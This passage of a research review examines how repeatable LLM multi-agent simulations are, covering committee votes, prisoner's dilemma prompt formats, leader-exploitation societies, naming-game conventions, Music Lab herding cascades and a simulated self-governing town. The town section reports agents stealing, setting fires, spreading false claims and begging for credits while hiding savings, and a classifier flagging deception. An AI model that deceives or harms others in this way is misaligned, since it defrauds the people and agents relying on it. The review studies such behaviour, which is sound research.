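These 15 cases come from deliberately chosen weak points, so they show that one word can change a decision but not how often it does. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also say that they didn't imitate the rounding errors of real hardware or compare the committee with a single agent writing alone. Still, the urn's ambiguity makes this kind of intervention necessary. Because everything else was identical, the altered word must have caused the altered decision in those three discussions. The hosted experiments can't show with the same certainty what caused the result of any particular run.

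Neither committee experiment tests constitutional amendment. The agents recommend one of a few fixed options, so a run can't invent a policy that no other run considered. They also decide only at the very end, so nothing they adopt binds them in later rounds. In a group that amends its own rules, a small difference has more ways to last, because an adopted phrase stays in force until the group repeals it. But votes can also erase differences. If two discussions differ in every sentence but both end with a majority for the same text, both runs continue with the same constitution, at least until the next amendment.

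### When interaction magnifies a change in the prompt

A researcher can also present the same information in another form, which changes more than an exact rerun does but less than using a different society would. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a change has a larger effect when agents interact. They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

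Each agent had a short persona that described it as a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote the persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version, 23.0% with the list and 97.0% with the table. The table repeats the list's four phrases word for word and adds only labels such as "Goal" and "Strategy".

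To measure the part played by interaction, Ye and colleagues had single agents play against four fixed programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one (tit-for-tat) copies the opponent's last move. They compared the average effect of a format change in those games with its effect when two language models played each other. The table gives both effects in percentage points of cooperation, first against the programs and then between two agents:

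| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | 27.1 → 75.2 | 31.5 → 77.7 | 7.0 → 35.7 | 10.1 → 1.3 |
| Prose to table | 58.9 → 1.2 | 42.9 → 14.3 | 7.4 → 36.0 | 5.5 → 7.7 |
| List to table | 31.8 → 74.0 | 24.4 → 63.3 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 5.4 → 6.3 |

For three of the four models, switching from prose to a list had a larger effect when agents played each other than when they played the programs. But for GPT-5.2, switching from prose to a table had almost no effect when agents played each other, although it had the largest effect of all against the programs. This is probably because a pair of agents can settle into a stable pattern. Two agents that both start by cooperating and reciprocate cooperation will cooperate throughout, whatever they would have done against a program that always defects. A format that makes one of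 them defect early can instead start a run of retaliation. Slightly different versions of an agent can therefore end up with the same result or opposite ones, depending on which pattern each version settles into.

Ye and colleagues made the same comparison for the description of the game, which they phrased neutrally, morally or in terms of risk, and for the format in which agents read the history of play. Interaction magnified the effect in only nine of the 48 combinations of model and format change, damped it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. Many of the damped effects were small to begin with, and the confidence intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons.

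Both players get the new persona when two language models play each other, but only one does when a model plays against a program. Some of the magnification could therefore come from changing two prompts instead of one. Changing the prompt of only one model in a pair would have separated this from the effect of interaction. It would also have been closer to a voting group in which a single member words a proposal differently.

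In their second simulation, Ye and colleagues had 100 agents with fixed opinions post about AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. The researchers rewrote each agent's profile from a list into prose. GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action (posting, replying, reposting or doing nothing) in 99.7% of matched decisions, but picked the same agent to reply to or repost in only 55.1%. Their interactions across opinion groups rose by 5.15 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, these interactions fell by 7.35 points after the same rewrite. The two profiles weren't quite equivalent, because the list gives an opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose puts it in words. Matching agents by number might be easier for a model.

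When agents in the simulation could remember four rounds instead of two, interactions became more concentrated within opinion groups for three of the four models, with no detectable change for GPT-5.2. This concentration is a different outcome from the committees' λ, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that shorter memory kept runs closer together, but memory length affected group behavior in both settings.

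### Societies that start with and without a leader

A group's first rules could matter more than the format of its prompts. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated markets that changed the rules of exchange but kept the agents, their costs and the values they placed on goods fixed. Changing the rules alone shifted outcomes by about as much as large differences between model families did. However, the experiment measured the effect of rules while they were in force, and showing path dependence would require that effect to last once the agents are free to abandon those rules.

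*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) came closest to testing this. The study ran five matched pairs of societies, with 30 GPT-6 Luna agents in each society. In one society of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the leader of everyone else. In the other, all agents began independent, one volunteer became a leader, and the rest chose whether to join. Both societies then followed the same rules for 20 epochs of five rounds each. At the end of each epoch, agents could leave their group, join another or offer to lead a new one.

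Every group pays a fee of 1 per round, which its members share equally, and an independent agent pays the whole fee alone. A follower also pays 0.6 for giving up control, so joining is worthwhile only if a member's share of the fee is at most 0.4, which takes a group of at least three. But the leader can exploit any follower, taking 0.4 per round from it until the epoch ends, when the follower has to leave.

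In a small group, that departure hurts. A leader who exploits one follower for a whole epoch can expect to gain about 1.96. If the leader has seven members and never replaces the one who leaves, its share of the fee rises from 1/7 to 1/6 for the rest of the game, an expected loss of about 2.26. In a group of eight the expected loss is only about 1.70, so exploitation pays. The general condition for a leader to refrain is

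*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ δ⁵ / (0.4 × (1 − δ⁵)) ≈ 48.5,

where *m* is the size of the group and δ = 0.99 is the chance that the game continues after each round. The largest whole number that satisfies it is 7. Groups of three to seven are thus worth joining and, in theory, safe to belong to. With 30 agents, a society in which everyone belongs to such a group needs at least five leaders.

Societies that began under one leader broke up into several groups, and societies of independent agents also formed several groups. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that at least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 55 out of 100 epochs in the societies that began with a leader and in 62 out of 100 in the others. No society became stable. Leaders attracted followers, exploited them and lost them, and the agents who left formed new groups. Some groups reached 14 members, twice the theoretical limit.

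Some traces of the start may have remained:

| Outcome | Began under one leader | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with two or more groups of 3–7 | 55% | 62% |
| Followers' rounds under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that followers as a whole would have been better off alone. This happened in four of the five societies that began under one leader and in none of the others. The gap in exploitation is about the right size to explain this. In a group of five, a follower gains 0.2 per round over independence if the leader doesn't exploit it and loses 0.2 if the leader does, so followers lose overall once more than half of them are exploited. The exploited share was slightly above half in the societies that began under one leader and below half in the others.

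Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, with good reason. Even if the start had no effect, four pairs that differ would all differ in the same direction one time in eight. The averages also cover 19 epochs, so they don't show whether a difference lasted. An average gap of 10.7 percentage points could be a steady difference that lasted until the end, or a gap of about 50 points that vanished after four epochs. A steady difference would suggest that the start has a lasting effect, but if the gap vanished early, its average would shrink toward zero in a longer simulation. Exploitation rates for each epoch would distinguish the two cases.

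The design also made persistence unlikely. Exploited followers have to leave, so any leader who uses its power breaks up its own group. An agent that has left can't rejoin the same leader at once, but before each later choice it has a 50% chance of getting the option back. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reasonably added this rule to keep bans from piling up and fragmenting the society artificially, but it removes a source of irreversibility. In the terms of the ergodic theorem, a society in this design can get from almost any arrangement to almost any other. Past events could still affect later choices through the agents' memory, since every agent keeps a complete record of its own experience with each leader.

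The two starts were also more alike than their names suggest. Even the independent agents had only one leader available in the first epoch. The main difference was that they could decline to join. Agents could not vote on anything in any of the societies, and the fee, the cost of following and the rules on leaving never changed. A constitution that made its first leader hard to remove might well have lasted longer.

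The constant reshuffling under both starts is itself a regularity, of a kind that comparisons of final states can miss. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) looks for such regularities directly, in a world of 50 agents with personas, memories and no assigned goals. The researchers ran the world repeatedly from the same starting conditions and tested whether patterns of communication between the same two agents recurred more often than expected by chance. As the title indicates, they found structure that reappears. No equivalent study of voted rules exists yet, though it would be easy to count which amendments recur across runs and compare the result with a chance rate.

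The effect of the starting arrangement may also depend on the model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took 1,988 moments at which a Luna leader had decided whether to exploit someone and gave the same situations, with the same memories, to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. In situations from the societies that began under one leader, Luna started new exploitation 36.4% of the time and Sol 38.6%. In situations from the other societies, Luna's rate was lower, at 28.1%, but Sol's was higher, at 44.3%. In its written reasons, Sol focused on how easily new members would replace the old ones, while Luna more often mentioned the fees it would pay after losing them. The independent start that appeared to benefit Luna societies might therefore have been a disadvantage in a society of Sol agents. However, Sol only judged situations that Luna agents had created and never faced the consequences of its own choices.

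## Conventions and cascades in groups that hold no vote

A group can also settle on a norm that nobody proposed or ratified, such as greeting with a handshake or a bow. Groups of language-model agents form such norms too. Researchers have rerun these groups far more often than voting groups, in some cases thousands of times from the same start, because each agent only has to pick a word or a song. The results give a better idea of how often the outcome depends on chance and how often it depends on the model.

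### How pairs of agents settle on a shared word

The standard test is the naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't, but get no reward for agreement across the whole population. Each then sees the other's choice, and another random pair plays.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 agents play a game in pairs, with each agent choosing one of ten letters. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but didn't mention a wider population. Few pairs matched at first. But an agent that had just matched nearly always repeated its letter, and one that hadn't usually switched to its partner's, so a letter that happened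 to be slightly more common produced more matches and spread further. With three of the four models, the population settled on a single letter by about the 15th round. The oldest model, Llama-2-70b, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

### A group bias that no single agent shows

Some of the ten letters won far more often than the roughly one run in ten expected if they were interchangeable, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preferences explain part of this. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A, and every population settled on A. But in the main experiment, Llama-2-70b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had no detectable first-move preference among the ten letters, and their populations still favoured some of them.

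Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a two-letter game, with Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. Agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from half in 10,000 trials. The figure was 48.7% after one game and 56.3% after two. The table shows where the extra six points come from by pairing each two-game history with its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. If an agent treated the letters alike, the two figures in each row would add up to 100%.

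| Two-game history | Chance of choosing M next | The same after the mirror-image history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M | 84.8% | 54.9% | 139.7% |
| Played Q and saw M, then both played M | 100.0% | 0.4% | 100.4% |
| Both played Q, then played Q and saw M | 93.6% | 15.9% | 109.5% |
| Both played M twice | 99.9% | 1.1% | 101.0% |

Nearly four-fifths of the bias comes from the first row, where the agent has failed to match twice and has contradictory evidence about what others will play. The model leans towards M in that situation, and even a small lean spreads because later agents then meet M more often in successful games and repeat it.

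Testing a single agent with an empty memory would miss this lean. Similarly, a model that shows no preference between two tax rules when its memory is empty may still prefer one after a round in which neither got enough support. A researcher who wants to predict which rules a group will adopt should therefore also test the model with histories of failed proposals.

### How many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention

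Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with one convention and added a committed minority, meaning agents that always play the other letter. Above some critical size, the minority converts everyone else. Laboratory experiments with people put that size at about 25% of the group. With language models it ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B (one agent out of 48) to 67%, a majority, for Llama-2-70b (16 out of 24). The two results aren't quite comparable, since the Llama-3-70B agents remembered only three games instead of five, so a single committed partner could fill more of an agent's memory.

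The critical size also depends on which convention the group already has. Displacing the letter that tends to win from a blank start takes more committed agents than displacing the other one. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, even though every agent remembered only successful games with it.

So universal agreement doesn't by itself produce lock-in. If two Llama 3.1 populations started with opposite conventions, we'd expect both to end up with the stronger one. Researchers couldn't discover this just by watching populations form conventions from scratch. To learn whether a rule is locked in, they'd have to start some groups with that rule and others with its rival, and see whether both rules last.

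### When the size of a group makes the result predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a way to run the two-word game at almost any scale. An agent that remembers up to five games has only 1,365 possible memory states. They extracted and stored each model's probability of choosing each word in each state. The simulated agents then looked up these probabilities instead of calling the model. The results closely matched those from runs that called the models directly.

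One of their 11 word pairs was "White" and "African". For GPT-4o, the number of agents made a large difference to how often a population settled on "African". The last column applies the earlier formula, 2*p*(1 − *p*):

| Agents | Runs that settle on "African" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 0% |

With three agents, a couple of early chance choices fill most of the group's memory, but with 1,000, such choices largely cancel out before either word gets ahead, and the slight lean in how agents respond to their histories decides the result. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern in all four models they tested, but the group size at which chance stops mattering varied widely. Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "short" and "tall" were already predictable with two agents, while Qwen populations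 choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000 agents to become predictable.

Most voting experiments use groups near the small end of this range. Even with the same model, a group that small may well reach a different answer on every second or third rerun for some questions, while for others it may always reach the same one. So a researcher who finds that repeated runs end with the same rule on penalties can't assume that they will end with the same rule on redistribution.

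Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". The four models have nearly identical individual preferences for "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi-4 populations settle on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his". Large Llama populations often stayed mixed, with no agreed word, when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

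Flint and colleagues explain the predictability of large groups with an equation for an infinitely large population, which tracks the share of agents in each state of memory:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after playing one with memory *j*. The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the second counts those arriving. The equation is deterministic, so the starting shares determine all later shares. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point of the equation, and the question is whether the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

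For some models and word pairs, only agreement on the stronger word is stable. For others, agreement on either word is stable, but a population with blank memories starts on the stronger word's side of the boundary. In that second case, every large population that starts with blank memories would settle on the stronger word, so reruns would show no variation, even though a population that already agreed on the weaker word would keep it. Rerunning a group from a blank constitution could miss path dependence in the same way.

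### Networks that keep several conventions alive

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) assigned each of 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash three fixed neighbours and let only neighbours play each other. They tested eight networks and three memory lengths, and ran each combination 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 games each.

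The typical run quickly went from ten letters to three or fewer after about 200 games, when the average agent had played 25 times. Only a minority of runs had reached a single letter by then. Neighbours may match almost every time while the population as a whole stays divided, because different groups of neighbours can settle on different letters.

The networks fall into two kinds. In the decentralised ones, any agent is a few steps from any other. In those that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised, agents form clusters with few links between them, and more letters survived. A longer memory also left more letters alive in both kinds of network. Its effect on speed, however, went in opposite directions:

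| Network | Games until settled, remembering 2 | Games until settled, remembering 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised | 926 | 190 |

"Settled" means the number of letters in use had stopped falling, even if more than one remained. In a clustered network, agents with long memories quickly become sure of their neighbourhood's letter and keep using it. The agents that bridge two clusters do worst, because they remember conflicting evidence from both.

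Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the agents' decisions to two other models, which made the same choice about 95% of the time. They treat this as partial evidence that the results would hold for other models, and it probably is for the general pattern. It is weaker evidence of which letter would win, since Flint and colleagues found opposite conventions in models whose individual preferences were almost the same.

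A shared constitution removes one source of this fragmentation, because every agent reads the same text no matter how few neighbours it talks to. But if the software doesn't enforce a rule, two clusters could still read the same line about a "fair contribution" and settle on different amounts.

### The Music Lab with language models

The naming game rewards agents for matching, but copying can lead groups to different outcomes even without such a reward. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this with people in 2006. In their Music Lab experiments, visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The website assigned visitors to nine separate "worlds". In eight, people saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts. Success was more unequal and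 harder to predict in the worlds with counts, where a song with little appeal could become a hit after a lucky start.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with agents and 48 newly generated songs, which no model could have seen in training. Each agent has a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It reads the 48 titles, picks four, reads their lyrics and recommends one of them. The recommendation adds one to that song's count before the next agent goes. The agents don't talk to each other or earn points.

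Each of the 13 models had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts, and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. Eight of the influence worlds showed counts beside titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight showed the counts and sorted the titles by them (strong influence). The total across all models was 168,480 agents.

### Measuring how far parallel worlds drift apart

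A song's market share in a world is its share of all the recommendations there. Hashemi and colleagues took their measure of unpredictability from the original Music Lab:

*u*(*i*) = average over all pairs of worlds of |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)|

*U* = average of *u*(*i*) over all songs

where *p*ⱼ(*i*) is the market share of song *i* in world *j*. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. Here is a small example with three songs and three worlds:

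| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Average gap, *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Song B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Song C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

For song A the three gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.267. The average of the last column is *U* = 0.2. Multiplying *U* by half the number of songs gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make two typical worlds identical, which is easier to picture. Here that is 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.3, or 30%.

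With 48 songs, the multiplier is 24. Under strong influence, the average *U* for the 13 models was 0.0239, so about 57% of recommendations would have to move. To measure how much of this was noise, Hashemi and colleagues split the independent world into random halves of 720 agents 1,000 times and compared the halves. *U* between the halves was 0.0028, or about 7% of recommendations. Studies of voted rules rarely have a baseline like this, and here it leaves little doubt that seeing the counts made the worlds diverge.

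They also measured how far each influence world differed from the independent one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a song's share under influence and *q* its share without. If two songs are equally popular without influence and split 90 to 10 with it, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. One measure can rise without the other. When the list was sorted by popularity, Gemini 3 Flash's worlds moved further from independent judgement but no further from one another. Influence can push every run in the same direction, so that the runs agree on a result the agents wouldn't have chosen alone.

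### What the first 30 agents decide

The first 30 agents make up about 4% of an influence world. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share among those 30 with its share among everyone who came later, and compared that correlation with the one between influence worlds and the independent world. These are some of the results under strong influence, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Population | Match with the independent world | Match between first 30 and later |
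|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.389 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did. When influence was weak, this was still true of 12 models but not of people, whose later choices followed the songs' appeal (0.740) much more closely than the choices of the first 30 visitors (0.316).

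Shared taste would produce some of the match in the right-hand column even without any counts, because early and late agents run on the same model and like the same songs. It could explain most of the match for GPT-5, but not for Gemma 3 4B, where the songs' independent appeal predicts almost nothing. Gemma's next 690 agents still liked the songs that its first 30 happened to like.

Models that reason before answering diverged less as a group, with two of their worlds typically differing in about 37% of recommendations, against 70% for the other models. GPT-5 nano was an exception, since it reasons but still followed other agents' choices. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index also diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. But most of the reasoning models are also among the high scorers, and with 13 models it's hard to say which of the two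 matters.

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce *U* for the eight models without reasoning (0.0292 at 1.0 and 0.0306 at 0.7). A lower temperature makes the first few choices less random, but it may also make later agents choose the leading song more consistently. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced the differences a little, from 57% of recommendations to 48%.

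### Comparing agents with people

By these measures, most language models are more easily influenced than people. The average divergence from independent judgement was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under weak influence, unpredictability was higher than the human figure for every model, but when the list was sorted, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash fell slightly below the human figure.

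However, the two experiments differ in more than who took part. People heard the songs instead of reading the lyrics, decided how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the human version of weak influence, the songs appeared in a grid instead of a list. People are also more inclined than most of the models to pick whatever is at the top of a list, so part of their response to a sorted list comes from position, not popularity. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark and say that settling the matter would take a matched experiment with people. I'd put more weight on the comparisons between models, which all did the same task.

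Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of the 16 worlds, so good songs that had started badly were catching up. Among agents, the change went in different directions in different worlds and averaged about zero under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that more agents might eventually have corrected the ranking, but 720 were not enough.

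### What comes back when a whole society runs again

These experiments give agents a short list to choose from. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, 50 agents could post publicly, send private messages, join group chats or do nothing. The researchers ran the main version ten times on the model Qwen3.5-122B with the same personas and no fixed seeds, so the runs differed only in sampling and the resulting timing of the agents' turns.

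The society's general structure was similar in all ten runs, with 32 of 37 measures of the network and of behaviour stable across them. Agents contacted many others in the first hours, then dropped most of them and kept about three lasting partners each. A pair counted as lasting if it stayed in contact for seven consecutive hourly windows, and about 80 of the 1,225 possible pairs did.

Some of the same pairs also recurred across runs. Sociable agents tend to pair up in any run, so the researchers compared the pairs with those in randomly rewired networks where every agent kept its number of partners. Pairs that lasted in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as in the rewired networks, and those that lasted in at least five were 2.7 times as common.

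But this didn't happen in ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout. Only 11 pairs lasted in three or more runs, compared with about 21 expected by chance, and no pair lasted in four. The effect also didn't appear with three other sets of personas, which had five runs each. The persona result means little, because the effect also disappeared when the researchers looked at only five of the original ten runs. If a particular law in Rehm's fishery had a similarly moderate tendency to recur, five runs per model might not reveal it.

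Chance events within a run also affected the outcome. Similarity in personality hardly predicted which pairs of agents would last, but their first conversation did. Pairs whose emotional tone was well matched and unusually strong in their first two hours became lasting pairs 1.24 times as often as the average pair. The amount the two agents talked in those hours predicted the outcome at least as well, so tone may not be the cause.

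The researchers also tested how much of an agent's history its memory carries. They gave 20 agents the accumulated memory of a single agent with an authoritarian persona, without changing the recipients' own personas. The recipients' answers to personality questionnaires moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, though this one donor may have been unusually influential. A similar test would be useful in a voting group, where past events can survive in the constitution, in the agents' memories or in both. Wiping the memories and keeping the text, or the reverse, would show which of the two makes later votes depend on those events.

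### From visible counts to votes on rules

The economic theory of information cascades, which dates from 1992, describes people who stop relying on their own judgement once enough others have chosen. A cascade can occur only if later agents see what earlier ones chose. A single vote can therefore produce a cascade when agents vote in turn and see a running count, but not when they vote without seeing one another's ballots.

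The ten agents in the earlier example each favour a proposal with probability 0.6, and it needs seven votes to pass. This time they vote in turn and see the running count, and once one side leads by two, every later agent joins it. The first two agents agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and everyone else then follows them. If they disagree, the count is tied and the next two agents are in the same position, and so on.

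| | Hidden ballots | Visible count |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal gets at least seven votes | 38% | 66% |
| Two runs reach different results | 47% | 45% |
| All ten agents vote the same way | 0.6% | 52% |

Showing agents the running count makes the proposal far more likely to pass and makes most votes look overwhelming, but two runs still disagree almost as often as they do without it. Near-unanimous votes are therefore evidence that differences between runs come from the proposals only if the agents couldn't see the count. If they could, a vote of ten to nothing may have depended on who voted first. Real agents wouldn't follow such a crude rule, but Gemma 3 4B came fairly close with songs.

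The order in which agents act can matter in the same way before the ballot, when they discuss a problem or read one another's drafts. An experimenter could copy the Music Lab by giving the same proposals to two sets of eight groups, with agents seeing the count in only one set. The experimenter would then compare how much the final rulebooks differ within each set.

Other features of these experiments don't carry over to groups that vote. An agent can ignore a popular song, but an amendment applies to every agent at once, and software may enforce it. One early decision in a voting group can therefore have more effect than one early recommendation among 720 agents. Agents in the naming game can only change their convention one pair at a time. A group with binding votes can leave a bad convention faster, because a majority can replace a rule for everyone in a single session.

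Agents in the Music Lab experiment also act only once and can't take back a recommendation, so early accidents stay in the displayed counts until the end. Voters can repeal a bad rule, so the lack of correction that Hashemi and colleagues found may exaggerate how long an early mistake would last under a constitution. On the other hand, a rule can change what the agents want, whereas popularity doesn't change a song's appeal. A group that has spent 30 rounds building up savings under a low tax has reasons to keep the tax low that it didn't have at the start.

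## Open-ended simulated societies that govern themselves

Early decisions can affect later ones in more ways when agents spend days together, run short of resources and remember who wronged them. Akkil and colleagues built their simulated town to study this kind of slow change, and its five populations ended very differently. What we can conclude about voted rules from this result depends on where the laws came from and how often the experiment was repeated.

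### How the town works

The ten agents share a map of more than 40 places and a catalogue of more than 120 tools, many of which work only in a particular place. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more by pitching its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also ask for gifts or steal.

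The five founding articles cover amendments, civic participation, equality through contribution, changes of identity and the credit economy. They are not fully consistent, since Article 2 treats silence as a violation of civic duty, while Article 3 permits silence but forbids stagnation.

When a proposal passes, a separate language model called the Town Hall Administrator carries it out. It can add an article, register a tool that an agent has written, create a new agent or delete an existing one. Akkil and colleagues stress that such votes change the world irreversibly, but few of these changes happened in the runs they describe. Across all five worlds, the agents added two tools to the catalogue and no new agents to the population. The survivors in the mixed world passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux, and the administrator marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The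 survivors also adopted a protocol for welcoming Lux and published a letter to it.

### Five populations and five outcomes

The table gives the published run of each world. Its crime totals count successful punches, thefts and arson. The totals for the four worlds that had any crime come from the company's chart, as the blog alphai.cz (2026) reports it. Fortune's (2026) totals for the Gemini and GPT-5-mini worlds match the blog's.

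| World | Voting | New articles | Crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% yes | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% yes | 12 | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | Most active of the five, about 55% yes | 15 | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | Some proposals, no votes | 0 | 2 | 0, after about seven days |

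Some of these figures are uncertain. Fortune puts approval in the Grok world at 55–85% too. For the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, not 352. They attribute 28 fires to one agent, Flora, in that breakdown but 56 in their account of the same run.

Fighting alone does not explain why the Grok agents' society collapsed. The Gemini agents all survived despite committing far more crimes, and the GPT-5-mini agents all died despite committing almost none. Agents die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them. Theft can contribute to a death by taking credits the victim needs to recharge, but a peaceful agent that neglects to recharge also dies.

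### Where the Claude world's laws came from

The Claude agents adopted 12 measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that public research claims be testable, a system of trust scores and a market for exchanging credits. A later article dealt with accountability for wagers.

A proposal passed as soon as six agents besides its proposer had voted yes, so up to three agents may never have voted on it. The other nine agents could have cast 522 votes on the 58 proposals but cast 332. If every missing vote had been a no, approval would have been 62% instead of 98%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that 98% approval doesn't mean all ten agents wanted nearly every law. Since each proposal needed six yes votes, the roughly 325 cast were enough to pass at most 54 proposals.

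A proposal that reached the town hall was very likely to become law, even though agents are prompted not to vote for everything. The rules therefore depended mainly on what agents proposed. However, agents can comment on proposals and lobby one another before voting, so early support may have swayed some of them.

Much of the first day's agenda closely follows the prompts. Flora's assigned role is to push for taxes, bounties, penalties and redistribution, and to aim for an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. In the Claude world, Flora proposed "Inaction Tax: Redistributing Credits from Stagnant Agents". The rule on testable claims resembles Article 3 of the founding constitution, which requires a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration before any discovery is recognised. The rule on wagers fits the role of another agent, Kade, which is prompted to bet publicly and challenge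 others to wagers. The group had hardly any history on the first day, so these laws can't owe much to it.

The prompts alone weren't enough to produce a law taxing inactive agents, since all five worlds used the same prompts. In the Grok world, Flora also complained about tax evaders on the first day, but then stole credits from the agent it was accusing. The designers supplied the idea of taxing the inactive, and the model seems to have determined whether that idea became a law or an excuse for theft.

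If the Claude world ran again, the inaction tax would therefore probably come back, but laws that respond to events might not. One of the early laws may also have influenced later behaviour. The Claude world had no crime but the most confirmed lies, and a classifier flagged its agents for deception 29 times, starting on the tenth day. Eleven of the flags concerned two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. Akkil and colleagues say that the articles on falsifiability rewarded such experiments. The other 18 flags were for ordinary fraud, in which agents begged for credits while holding unspent ones.

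Votes probably mattered more in the mixed world. About 55% of ballots were yes, yet 15 new articles passed a 70% threshold, so some proposals must have been popular and others widely opposed. The agents rejected or abandoned several plans to recruit new members before they approved Lux. A rerun of that world could end with different rules because the agents voted differently, as well as because different proposals came to a vote.

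### The problem of one run per condition

Akkil and colleagues repeated each configuration and saw the same broad behaviour, but they don't say how many runs they did or how much the numbers varied. They released logs for only one representative run of each configuration. In their limitations section, they describe the results as illustrations, not causal claims about the models.

Any difference between two single runs combines the effect of the model with the effect of chance, and the runs alone don't show how large either effect is. The Claude world added 20 more articles than the Gemini world. If the number of articles added varied across repeated runs of one model with a standard deviation of 3, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the standard deviation were 8, two runs of the same model would differ by at least 20 articles about 8% of the time. The gap of three articles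 between the mixed and Gemini worlds would be unremarkable in both cases.

For a question about how societies develop, each society counts as a single observation, even though more than 70,000 actions were recorded across the five worlds. Actions within a run aren't independent, because one punch can set off a week of retaliation. Votes aren't independent either, since an agent that wins one may be more willing to support its allies in the next.

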